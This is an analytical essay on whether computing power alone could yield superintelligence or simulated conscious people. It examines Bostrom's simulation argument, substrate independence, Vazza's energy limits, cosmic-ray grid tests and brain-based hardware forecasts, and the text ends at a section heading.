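# Is computing power enough for superintelligence or simulated worlds? The objection that something is missing

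## The two claims and the terms they use

Computing power is the number of elementary operations a machine performs per second, or in total for one job, together with its memory. AI researchers count these operations in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Two well-known predictions rest partly on estimates of future machines' computing power. One is that machines will far exceed human intelligence. The other is that future computers could run simulated worlds with conscious people in them. Critics of both predictions reply that computing power cannot produce either result without some further ingredient, but they disagree about what that is.

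The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote influential versions of both claims. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people in "practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person, such as holding a live conversation. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, introduced the ancestor simulation, a simulation of the entire mental history of humankind, and used it to argue that we may be living in one.

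### A strong form and a moderate form

Each prediction has a strong form and a moderate form. In the strong form, enough computing power produces the result by itself, so a machine that performs as many operations per second as a brain will have a mind. In the moderate form, enough computing power produces the result when combined with the right software, which people can obtain in some way, such as writing it, training it or copying it from a brain.

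Bostrom holds the moderate form in both papers. "Superintelligence requires software as well as hardware", he wrote in 1998, and in 2003 he said that we still lack both the hardware and the software for conscious minds in computers. A reader could easily come away with the strong form, though, because in the 2003 paper he says little about software beyond remarking that there are persuasive arguments that continued progress will supply it, and then spends pages on operations per second. He discussed software more fully in 1998, when he went through candidate learning rules and asked how much structure a brain has at birth. An argument that computing power alone is not enough therefore does not refute the moderate form, and the dispute with Bostrom is over whether the software can be obtained.

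### What a faster computer gains

A program is a list of instructions, and hardware is the physical machine that carries them out. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by the mathematician Alan Turing (1950), describes a computer as having a store of information, a unit that performs single operations, and a control that makes sure the machine follows its instructions in order. The instructions are kept in the store as numbers, alongside the data, so one can give the machine a new job by changing the contents of the store without changing the hardware. This makes a general-purpose computer universal, meaning that, given enough time and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can run.

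The same paper describes a device simple enough to show what speed adds. A wheel moves every second from position 1 to 2, 2 to 3, or 3 back to 1, unless a lever holds it still. A lamp is lit only when the wheel is in position 3. A computer that stores these rules can imitate the device. If it starts from position 1 with the lever off, it prints "off, off, on, off, off, on" and continues the pattern for as long as it runs.

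We can give the same rules to two computers. One is the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer of wheels and cards that Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century and never completed. The other is the electronic machine that stood in Manchester in 1950, which Turing estimated to be about a hundred times faster. If the Manchester machine took one second to compute a stretch of the lamp's history, the Engine would take about a hundred, and the two printouts would be identical. If we then swapped the wheel for one with four positions, neither computer could imitate it until somebody supplied new rules, and the Manchester machine's greater speed would not help to supply them.

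However, extra memory can let a machine run new programs, because some programs are too large for a small machine's memory. The physicist David Deutsch allowed for this in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), where he wrote that extra hardware soon stops enlarging the set of functions a machine can compute, provided that its memory is effectively unlimited.

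The other qualification matters more for AI. A computer can run a program that searches for other programs, for instance by adjusting a network of artificial neurons bit by bit until its answers improve. Speed helps people get new software this way, because a search that is hopeless on a slow machine may finish in a week on a fast one. Better methods also help, and researchers use the term algorithmic efficiency for how much less computing a better method needs to reach the same result. But somebody has to supply the search program and something for it to learn from. Bostrom wrote that a brain-like learning machine would need, besides hardware, appropriate learning rules, an adequate initial architecture and a rich stream of sensory input. Computing power and software are therefore less cleanly separated than the wheel example suggests, but they are still distinct.

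### Can a program reproduce a brain?

Universality concerns what computers can do with programs, so it doesn't establish that a program exists for a brain, which is a physical object that nobody designed as a computer. The physical Church-Turing thesis supplies that step. It is the claim that for every physical process, some standard computer program can reproduce it.

The name can be confusing because the claim that Turing and the logician Alonzo Church made in 1936 was about people, as Copeland and Shagrir (2019) explain in *The Church-Turing Thesis*. "Computers" were then clerks who calculated by rote, and Turing and Church claimed that a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) can compute any function that an idealised clerk can. Their claim doesn't cover brains or weather. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, recent writers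 in the philosophy of mind often misunderstand it.

Deutsch put forward a physical version in 1985 that required perfect simulation. He showed that a Turing machine could not achieve this if classical physics were true, because classical quantities vary continuously and a system therefore has more possible states than there are finite inputs to describe them. He therefore defined a universal quantum computer, which he argued could simulate physical systems perfectly. It can compute only the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine, but it performs some tasks faster.

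For arguments about brains, a looser wording is enough. In *Physical Computability Theses*, Copeland and Shagrir state it as the "bold thesis", which says that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. This is stronger than their modest thesis, which covers only physical devices that compute, and weaker than their "super-bold" thesis, which says that a program can also answer every question about a system's behaviour. For example, a computer might track the positions of the planets to any desired accuracy, even though there may be no program that can determine whether such a system stays stable for ever. So an unanswerable question about a system would not show that the system can't be simulated.

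Nobody knows whether the bold thesis is true. Copeland and Shagrir treat all three versions as open empirical hypotheses, and Quanta Magazine (2015) reported that no one had deduced even a relaxed form of Deutsch's principle from the laws of physics, partly because physicists have no settled theory of quantum gravity. The physicist Roger Penrose has conjectured that some mathematical insight is non-computable, which would make the bold thesis false if the insight comes from a physical process in the brain. A physical source of endless random digits might also refute the thesis, because Church showed that no program can generate an infinite, truly random sequence. But such a source seems unlikely to undermine either prediction, since Turing noted that an observer cannot normally tell a machine with a random element from one that takes its choices from a fixed string of digits.

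The thesis also doesn't limit how much computation a program can use. A program that needs longer than the age of the universe to reproduce one second of a brain still satisfies it, so we need estimates of computing power to judge whether such a program is practical to run.

### From a simulated brain to a mind

Even if the program exists and a computer runs it, a mind might not result, and the simulation prediction requires one. Substrate independence is the claim that a mind can exist in any material that carries out the right computations.

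The claim comes from a wider view called functionalism, which defines a mental state by what causes it, how it affects other states, and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, pain is whatever state injury typically causes and which in turn causes distress and an urge to pull the hand away. Clocks are also defined by what they do, so a clock can use a pendulum or a quartz crystal as long as it keeps time. If minds are like this too, and what they do is computation, then a mind doesn't have to be made of nerve cells.

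Bostrom assumes substrate independence, though he concedes that it is somewhat controversial. He does not need full functionalism, only the claim that a computer would in fact have experiences if it copied the computational processes of a human brain in fine detail, say down to individual synapses (the connections between nerve cells). He does not assume that human-like behaviour would be enough. He does assume that neurotransmitters and other chemicals affect experience only through their influence on the brain's computational activity.

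A remark by Turing seems to support this. Babbage's Engine was not electrical, yet it was equivalent to later electrical computers, so Turing concluded that the use of electricity in both brains and computers cannot be theoretically important. He is right about computing, but a critic can accept this point and still hold that experience depends on the material. Experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness, means that there is something it is like to be the system. Similarly, a critic can accept the physical Church-Turing thesis and reject substrate independence.

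### Three senses of "understanding"

People who say that computers lack understanding may mean any of three things, and the evidence that would answer them differs.

Competent performance is the easiest to test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing imagined an oral examination of a machine that has written a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Examiners use such questions to find out whether a student has only memorized something. A machine that kept answering this well would understand the sonnet in the sense of performing competently.

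The ability to create explanations is different from competent performance. Suppose all the doctors in a town blame an outbreak on bad air. One of them notices that the sick drank from the same pump, and she comes up with an idea found in no textbook, that something invisible in the water carries the disease. A student who later learns her theory and applies it perfectly shows competent performance, but he has not shown that he could have thought of it. Deutsch's later objection to AI concerns the ability to create explanations.

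Understanding can also mean grasping a meaning as a conscious subject does. Turing quotes Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor who demanded in 1949 that a machine "not only write it but know that it had written it", and that it feel pleasure at its successes and grief when its valves fuse. In Jefferson's sense, a reader understands "summer's day" if the phrase calls up a feeling of warmth. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument is about this kind of understanding.

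### Four things that might be missing

The candidates for the further ingredient fall into four kinds. Each would block different things if the critic were right.

| What is missing | Example | Would it block superintelligence? | Would it block simulated people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | The wiring of a brain and the strengths of its connections | Only by the route of copying a brain | Yes, until someone takes them, if the people are to be copies of brains |
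| An undiscovered program | A learning rule, or a theory of how people create explanations | Yes, until someone finds it or copies it from a brain | Only if copying a brain fails |
| A non-computable process | A step in human thought that no program can reproduce | Only if no computable method performs as well | Yes, on a standard computer, if minds depend on it |
| A physical property | Something about living tissue that a simulation does not have | No | Yes: the behaviour could remain, without experience |

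Measurements matter most for brain emulation, which is a simulation of a particular nervous system detailed enough to behave as the original does. A decayed brain cannot be measured, so an exact copy of the person it belonged to is impossible. But Bostrom's argument also allows for simulations of people who only resemble our ancestors, and general knowledge of brains might be enough for those.

Emulation also means that a missing program need not block both predictions. Someone who copies a brain in enough detail copies whatever program it runs, without having to understand that program. In practice, measurements and programs are hard to separate. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that neuroscientists could not say what structure a brain has at birth, or how much of it a simulation must preserve, which was a lack of both data and theory.

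Research might supply missing measurements and programs, so their absence counts against the strong form and against early dates. To defeat the moderate form, a critic has to show that research can't supply them. A non-computable process would be a more serious problem because no software could make up for it, although engineers might one day build a different kind of machine that uses the process. A missing physical property would not affect the machine's abilities.

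### Why the two predictions need different evidence

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether the system is conscious, so performance can settle whether a machine qualifies. Testing this is hard, because "practically every field" is a wide requirement and a high score on one test is evidence about the tasks in that test. But a machine that outdid the best people at science, strategy, persuasion and everything else the definition covers would be superintelligent even if it felt nothing.

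Asking a simulated person whether it feels anything gives no evidence either way. An emulation that behaves exactly as the original person did will say yes, because the original would have, and the same computation produces that answer whether or not any experience goes with it.

Turing thought this proved too much, since by the same standard nobody could know that other people think. Instead of arguing about it, he said, we keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks". This is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty. But our evidence about other people includes their having brains like ours as well as their behaviour, and a simulated person has no such brain. We would have to rely instead on a theory of which features of brains go with experience. Researchers can check such a theory against people who report what they feel, but someone must then extend it to machines built quite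 differently. Turing granted that there was a mystery about consciousness but said that he did not need to solve it to answer his own question, which was about performance. Anyone who predicts conscious people inside a computer needs to solve at least enough of it to say whether the computer has the features that matter.

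## Bostrom's simulation argument and the cost of simulating a world

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom notes that other philosophers have argued for substrate independence and takes it "as a given". He doesn't try to work out whether a computer has the features that go with experience. The rest of his case is an estimate of the computing power a simulation would need, followed by a short probability argument.

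The argument concerns "posthuman" civilisations, which have acquired most of the technology that known physical laws allow. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisation at our level ever becomes posthuman, almost no posthuman civilisation is interested in running ancestor simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. He does not conclude that we live in a simulation. In 2003 he thought it sensible to divide belief roughly evenly among the three. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) he gives the third a "substantial probability" and declines to put a number on it.

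### The cost of one human history

Simulating a world takes computing power for the brains in it and for their surroundings. Bostrom used two estimates for a brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, where researchers had already reproduced one function of the nervous tissue (enhancing contrast) on a computer, and scaled the computation up to a whole brain, which gives about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The other estimate, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire, is 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. Bostrom allowed that the inner workings of synapses might require more, but he also expected some of the computation to be unnecessary, because he thinks brains have a lot of redundancy to make up for noisy components.

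Bostrom estimated that simulating human history would take little more computing power than simulating the brains of the people in it. He called a simulation of the entire universe down to the quantum level "obviously infeasible", but thought it unnecessary because the simulation only has to keep the people in it from noticing anything wrong. The simulator could leave out the fine structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in a highly compressed form, and supply microscopic detail when somebody looks through a microscope.

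In a footnote, Bostrom multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each and 30 million seconds a year, which gives 1.5 × 10²⁰ seconds of human life. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, the total is 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations. He gives the range as 10³³ to 10³⁶, which is fifteen times too low at both ends.

The slip makes no difference to the argument. Bostrom compared the computation required with a rough estimate of 10⁴² operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. He wrote that such a machine could run all of human mental history with less than a millionth of its power for one second. With the corrected product, it might need fifteen millionths. Even at this highest estimate of the computation required, it could run about 67,000 histories every second, or about two trillion a year. Bostrom himself said that an error of several orders of magnitude would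 matter little, and on his figures he is right.

Nobody has built anything like this machine, though the figure of 10⁴² assumes only mechanisms that engineers and physicists already understand. Bostrom wrote that the argument works equally well if the hardware takes hundreds of thousands of years to develop.

### From one history to a fraction of all observers

Suppose that an average civilisation contains H people before it becomes posthuman. Let P be the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, W the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and N the average number of simulations that an interested civilisation runs. For every H people in an original history there are then P × W × N × H people in simulated ones. To get the fraction of people who live in simulations, we divide the simulated people by the total. H cancels,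 leaving:

fraction in simulations = (P × W × N) ÷ (P × W × N + 1)

If one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested one runs a million, then P × W × N is 100. There would be a hundred simulated histories for each original one, and 100/101 of all people, about 99%, would live in simulations.

Raising N pushes the fraction towards 1 unless P or W is tiny. If each interested civilisation ran a planet-sized computer for one year and simulated two trillion histories, most people would live in simulations unless fewer than one civilisation in two trillion both became posthuman and took an interest. Bostrom therefore arrives at three alternatives: P is close to zero, W is close to zero, or the fraction is close to one.

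If a fraction x of all observers with experiences like ours live in simulations, and nothing we know indicates which group we belong to, then our credence (degree of belief) that we live in one should be x. Bostrom compares this to a gene with no visible effects. Someone who knows that 30% of the population carries it, and hasn't been tested, should be 30% confident of carrying it. This inference seems reasonable as long as living in a simulation, like the gene, leaves no trace in what we experience.

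### What happens if nobody finds the program

Bostrom granted in 2003 that the software for conscious minds did not exist, but his formula has no separate term for it. A civilisation could survive, build planet-sized computers and want to simulate its ancestors, yet never find a program that does what a brain does. If every interested civilisation fails in this way, N is zero and nobody lives in a simulation, even though P and W may both be large. All three of Bostrom's alternatives are then false.

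One can rescue the argument by counting a civilisation as posthuman only once it has the program. P would then be close to zero. But we could no longer infer from this, as Bostrom does, that humanity will probably die out before reaching that stage, because our descendants could flourish for a billion years without the program.

In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) avoids this difficulty by concluding that either there are "sim blockers" or we are probably simulated. A sim blocker is anything that prevents large numbers of conscious, humanlike simulations from being created. His list includes extinction and lack of interest. It would also count as a sim blocker if nobody could find the right program, or if simulated people felt nothing.

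### The missing term for experience

Bostrom says he is calculating the fraction of observers "with human-type experiences" who live in simulations. His formula includes terms for civilisations, simulations and people, but none for whether the simulated people have experiences. He could leave that term out because he had assumed substrate independence at the start, but anyone who doubts the assumption needs to include it.

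We can account for this objection in Bostrom's formula by multiplying P × W × N, wherever it appears, by E, the fraction of simulated people who have experiences. If the right computation is enough for experience, E is 1 and the formula is unchanged. If it isn't, E is 0, and so is the fraction of observers who are in simulations. However many simulated people there were, we could not be among them, because none would have experiences.

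We don't know which of these is true, so we have to work with credences. Leave aside biological brains that someone has wired up to a simulated environment. Then:

credence that I live in a simulation = credence that computation suffices for experience × credence that I live in a simulation, given that it does

There is nothing to add for the case where computation doesn't suffice, because in that case anyone who has experiences isn't a simulated person.

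Someone who follows Bostrom's even split among the three alternatives would give one third to living in a simulation if she were sure that computation sufficed. If she is only 10% confident that it does, her credence that she lives in a simulation should be 10% × 1/3, or about 3%. If she were 90% confident, her credence should be 30%.

Some evidence suggests that experts lean towards the higher figure. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey, asked how likely it is that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. The median answer among the 66 people who replied was 90%, and the most common was 100%. However, Bostrom needs the stronger claim that copying the computations of a human brain is enough for subjective experience. Anyone who accepts his claim must also accept the weaker one, so if the respondents were consistent, their median answer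 for his claim would be at most 90%.

Chalmers makes nearly the same calculation in reply to a sceptic, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. He gives a 10% chance that conscious humanlike simulations are possible and a 10% chance that somebody makes many of them. Assuming the two are independent, he multiplies them to get 1%. He thinks sim blockers, the obstacles to such simulations, are less likely than Godfrey-Smith does, and offers 1% as a figure that even a doubter should accept. But sceptics dispute starting figures of this kind. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios Reply to Chalmers*, holds that some of the main reasons given for substrate independence are not good ones, and integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, ties experience to the physical machine instead of the program.

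A large N does not necessarily overwhelm this doubt, although the formula appears to show that it does. With trillions of simulations, even a 10% chance that they contain conscious people seems to leave an enormous number of conscious simulated people. Putting 0.1 into the formula for E, with P and W at one in a hundred and N at two trillion, gives a fraction above 99.9999%.

If we doubt whether computation produces experience at all, a 10% chance that simulated people are conscious means a 10% chance that all of them are, not that 10% of them are. Suppose a stranger offers you lottery tickets, and you think there is a 90% chance that the whole lottery is a fraud. Buying a million tickets may give you an excellent chance of winning if the lottery is genuine, but your overall chance can't rise above 10%, because the tickets are either all good or all worthless. Likewise, extra simulations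 can make it nearly certain that I live in one if computation suffices for experience, but my overall credence can only approach 10%.

It would be different if we knew that computation was enough but that simulators simulated most of their characters crudely. Bostrom discusses such "shadow-people", whom the computer simulates only well enough to fool the others. If nine in ten simulated people were shadow-people without experiences, E would really be 0.1, and a large N would easily make up for it.

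Some philosophers would resist this reasoning at another point, because they hold that my existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. On this principle, called the self-indication assumption, a vast number of simulations should make us more confident that computation suffices. Bostrom's argument doesn't use this principle. His own rule is about which observer one is, and he says it doesn't in general tell us how to divide belief between rival theories of the world.

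### The software that fills in the world

The low estimate of the computing power needed to simulate human history also depends on having a program that can determine what each person is about to observe and supply the details in time.

In 2003 Bostrom said that a posthuman simulator would have enough computing power to keep track of what everyone believes, and could therefore fill in the microscopic world whenever somebody was about to look at it. This argument moves quickly from having enough computing power to having a method for using it. A computer that simulates a chemist's brain at the level of synapses holds a long list of connection strengths and firing times. To prepare for her next measurement, it must work out from this list that she is about to take a sample out of a freezer, and what would look normal to her.

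A simulation that invents each detail only when someone observes it must also keep the details consistent. Say a researcher finds a layer of volcanic sulphur in a Greenland ice core and dates it to a particular year. A historian who has never met her may later read in a monastery's chronicle that the sun was dim that summer. The two records ought to agree, and so should tree rings that nobody will cut for another fifty years. The program must therefore store, or be able to reconstruct, every eruption for which someone has already seen evidence.

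The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has made this point against Bostrom. *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) reports that she asks what algorithm could pick out the conscious parts of a simulation, read their intentions and fill in the rest without a visible inconsistency. She uses climate models to show how hard approximation is. They can't calculate weather on scales below tens of kilometres, but small-scale events affect large-scale ones, so modellers have to approximate them. They get the approximations about right only because they can check them against observations.

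Bostrom answers in the FAQ that superintelligent AI would perfect the methods beforehand, invent and render details while the simulation ran, and patch any inconsistencies. If somebody in the simulation noticed a fault, the simulator could edit their memory, or go back to a saved state and run the episode again. He adds that even an ordinary brain can produce a dream that convinces the dreamer. But a dream has to convince only one person, who usually isn't checking for faults and can't compare observations with anyone else.

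The appeal to superintelligence is a better answer, but it makes the low estimate of computing power depend on the other disputed prediction, that of superintelligence. If superintelligence required a program that no one had discovered, simulators might still copy brains, and they could perhaps have fast-running copies of human engineers work on the simulated environment. Or they could use more computing power to calculate more of the physics. Bostrom's estimate doesn't include the computing power for either approach.

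Bostrom's estimate also leaves out the computing that a superintelligence would use, but this is probably not a serious problem. If simulating the rest of the world took a thousand times as many operations as simulating the brains, the planet-sized computer could still run about 67 simulations of human history a second. The main uncertainty is whether anybody can write the program.

### Vazza's case that the hardware is insufficient

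The computing resources a simulation needs rise very quickly as it calculates more of the physics. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) calculates these requirements and argues that no computer in a universe like ours could simulate our world. His objection is based on the energy and time required. Other physicists announced a mathematical disproof the same year, which concerns what programs can compute at all.

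Vazza combines two physical limits. The first is the Bekenstein bound, the most information that a region of space can hold. It equals 2πER ÷ (ħc ln 2) bits, where E is the energy inside the region, R is its radius, c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The second is the least energy a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit, kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Vazza sets T at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe. A warmer computer would need more energy, so this choice favors the simulators. Multiplying the number of bits by the energy per bit gives the energy needed to encode the region once.

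| What the computer simulates | Finest detail | Information | Energy to encode it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits | 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ erg |
| The Earth in full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits | 2.55 × 10⁵⁹ erg |
| The Earth at low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits | 4.3 × 10³⁵ erg |

An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule, and 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm is the Planck length, which is far smaller than anything physicists can measure. The visible universe contains about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ erg even if we count all its mass as energy, so a full simulation of it would need some 10³⁰ times more energy than there is. For the Earth in full detail, simulators would have to convert the stars of an entire globular cluster into energy, and then spend about as much again at each step of the simulation. (Vazza's summary table gives 3.0 × 10⁵⁹ erg for this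 case, but his formula yields the 2.55 × 10⁵⁹ in his text.)

In the low-resolution Earth case, the simulator skips any detail too fine for people to have detected. Vazza looked for the finest detail that our observations require. Particle colliders probe very small distances, but only at their own sites, and the most energetic cosmic rays reach only the air above us. But neutrinos pass through the whole planet, and detectors have recorded one with an energy of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm. He concludes that the simulation must be at least that fine all the way through the Earth.

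Storing such an Earth is surprisingly affordable. The energy equals what the Sun radiates in two minutes, and Vazza grants that a fairly advanced civilisation might have access to it. Running it is much harder. A neutrino crosses 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm in about 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, so one simulated second takes more than 10³¹ steps. Even if the simulators used a black hole as their computer, which on Vazza's account gives the fastest processing that physics allows, one simulated second would take between 4.2 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds. That is between 1.3 million and about 100 million years. (Vazza prints 14 million years for the shorter time, which is a slip in converting the seconds.)

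Vazza also considered a simulator that could somehow work with time steps of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, about the shortest interval measured directly. Each simulated second would then take up to about three hours to compute. The people inside wouldn't notice the delay, but he estimates that the simulator would need 10⁴⁴ to 10⁴⁷ erg per second, a power comparable to that of colliding galaxy clusters and quasars.

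Updating 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits at each of those 10³¹ steps takes roughly 4 × 10⁸² operations for one second of the low-resolution Earth. Bostrom's highest estimate for the whole of human history, after correction, is 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations, though the two men are estimating different things.

### What Vazza refutes

Bostrom replies in the FAQ that critics who assume a fully comprehensive simulation "miss the point", and names Vazza as an example. This is a fair criticism of Vazza's calculations for the universe and for the fully detailed Earth, but less fair for the low-resolution Earth, where Vazza does let the simulator use less computation. Even there, however, Vazza requires the same fine grid throughout the planet at every moment, while Bostrom's simulator would calculate nothing inside the Earth and would only have to make a neutrino detector show a believable reading.

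Vazza comes close to allowing this. In a footnote, he grants that the simulator could use a modest amount of extra computing to produce fake data to keep astronomers busy. He doesn't explain why it couldn't also fake the data from a neutrino detector.

Vazza's figures may also be too high because he estimates the information a simulation needs from the Bekenstein bound, which gives the maximum a region can hold, and a region may hold less. He acknowledges that fewer bits might describe how a system actually changes, but thinks it implausible that this could lower the requirement by several orders of magnitude.

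He does discuss simulations that produce only experiences. He writes that simulating one person's brain, with everything else a hallucination, puts no obvious strain on the computer. With many people, however, the shared world has to be consistent, and he says that this quickly escalates into a model of the Earth down to very small scales once people do physical experiments. Edge and Brown (2026) contest his result in a commentary with the same title as his paper, *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*. In their account of the dispute, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they accept that his three conclusions are probably correct but say that he merely asserts the escalation. They think a simulation needs to give consistent answers only where people ask questions and can leave everything else uncalculated.

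The escalation has two parts, and the first is better supported. Chalmers argues that a simulation of one person or one city tends to grow. If he returns to New York with detailed memories of San Francisco, something must have generated them, and the obvious way is to simulate San Francisco and the people he met there. This extends the simulation from one mind to most of the Earth's inhabitants, whom Bostrom had already included in his estimate. Extending it further, to a grid of 10⁻²¹ cm throughout the planet, requires showing that no program that uses less computation could keep the experimental results consistent. Vazza hasn't shown this, and Edge and Brown haven't shown that such a program exists.

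They also suggest that experience may take little computing to simulate, citing Markus Meister and Jieyu Zheng's estimate that a human being takes in and acts on only about 10 bits per second. This is poor evidence of how much computing a simulation would need, because a chess move also contains only a few bits, yet finding it can take a great deal of computing.

Vazza (2026) replied on Mastodon that he stood by his result and had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test. He has refuted the idea that simulators in a universe like ours could produce our world by calculating its physics everywhere at a uniform fine scale. He leaves open the possibility of simulators whose universe has different physical constants. He drew a million such universes at random and found combinations that would make a low-resolution simulation of Earth feasible, though with constants very different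 from ours. This possibility does little to help a defender of the simulation argument, because Bostrom's evidence that simulations are feasible comes from the physics of this universe.

Vazza's calculation makes software more important to the question of what is missing. If simulators had enough computing power to calculate everything, they could rely on the laws of physics to keep the ice cores and the chronicles consistent. On his figures they don't, so they need a program that keeps a world convincing while leaving most of it out.

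### Looking for a grid in cosmic rays

An observation might settle the matter if a simulation left marks on the world it simulates. The best-known proposal for such a test is *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, by the physicists Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012). Physicists already simulate the force that holds atomic nuclei together, in volumes a few proton widths across, by replacing continuous space with a grid of points. Beane and colleagues supposed that future simulators would model a whole universe on a cubic grid, using the version of this method that is crudest and needs the least computation, and asked what the inhabitants would see.

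On a grid, as on a chessboard, moving along a row differs from moving along a diagonal. Particles of ordinary energy have wavelengths that span so many grid points that the difference averages out. At extreme energies the wavelength shrinks towards the grid spacing, and a particle's behaviour begins to depend on its direction. The most energetic particles known are cosmic rays, whose numbers fall steeply at the highest energies. The usual explanation is that protons above about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts lose energy by colliding with radiation left over from the early universe. A coarse enough grid would also impose a maximum energy, and the highest-energy cosmic rays would then arrive in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube.

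Beane and colleagues used the energies that cosmic rays reach to calculate that the grid spacing can be at most about 10⁻²⁷ metres. Their other tests, such as the magnetism of the muon (a heavy relative of the electron), gave much weaker limits. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible observable signs of technology, still lists a direction-dependent energy limit as something to look for.

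Finding the cubic pattern would be strong evidence for a grid, although Beane and colleagues note that a background field with a preferred direction could also make directions unequal. Not finding it would be much less informative, because if the spacing is much smaller than their limit, ordinary collisions remove the most energetic protons before the grid can affect them. Physicists also have improved grid methods that hide many of the traces, and Beane and colleagues think all but the earliest universe simulations would probably use them.

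A simulator who saved computation in the way Bostrom describes would not use such a grid. Bostrom calls a uniform grid across the observable universe "wildly computationally profligate" and expects simulators to generate plausible impressions from crude models of each person's surroundings. The cosmic-ray data would then look just as they would in an unsimulated universe. An observation counts against a hypothesis only if it is less likely under that hypothesis than under its rivals, so a null result would count against crude grids but not against Bostrom's kind of simulation. By the same reasoning, it would not support that kind of simulation either.

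Bostrom accepts that a simple physics experiment is unlikely to settle the question, and looks for indirect evidence about his other alternatives. If humanity approached technological maturity without facing any clear danger, extinction would become less likely and the simulation alternative more likely. If we went on to run ancestor simulations ourselves, he wrote in 2003, this would be strong evidence against both extinction and lack of interest, and we would have to conclude that we live in a simulation. But running them would only show that we had the hardware and the programs. The simulated people would say they were conscious whether they were or not, so someone who was 10% confident that computation suffices for experience would have no reason to change that estimate.

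## Forecasts of human-level AI from computing power

Before Bostrom used estimates of the brain's computing power to work out how much computing a simulated history would need, he and Moravec had used them to predict when machines would match human intelligence. The method compares an estimate of how many operations per second a brain performs with the speed of current computers, and assumes that computer speed will keep doubling at the present rate. Multiplying the number of doublings still needed by the time each one takes gives the time remaining until computers match the brain.

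Large errors in the brain estimate make little difference to that date. If speed doubles every year, an estimate a thousand times too low puts the date only ten years too early. But the forecast also assumes that intelligence arrives soon after the hardware does, which we can now check.

### Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina. A human retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the brain.

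That last step is the weakest, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec also says that the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion. Scaling by neuron count would give only 10¹².

Moravec supported his estimate of the brain's computing power with chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips that did the work of about 3 × 10¹² ordinary instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make the two evenly matched. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction, so the match gives little support to his estimate.

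Moravec based his forecast on when the hardware would become cheap. He argued that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial person when there were plenty of real ones. He expected home computers costing about $1,000 to reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second before 2030. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with computers of that speed to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

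Bostrom took Moravec's figure as his lower estimate of the brain's computing power. For the upper one, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, so speeds would have to double about six times to reach the lower estimate and sixteen times to reach the upper. Assuming that speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, he calculated that supercomputers would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper between 2015 and 2024.

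Bostrom made a separate estimate for the software, "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about how brains learn by about 2012. In 2008 he added that he had only meant to outline a case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he thought there was less than a 50% chance of it arriving by then.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil chose 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed in 2023. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes these figures in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), where he argues against all forecasts of this kind.

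### What AI could do when the hardware arrived

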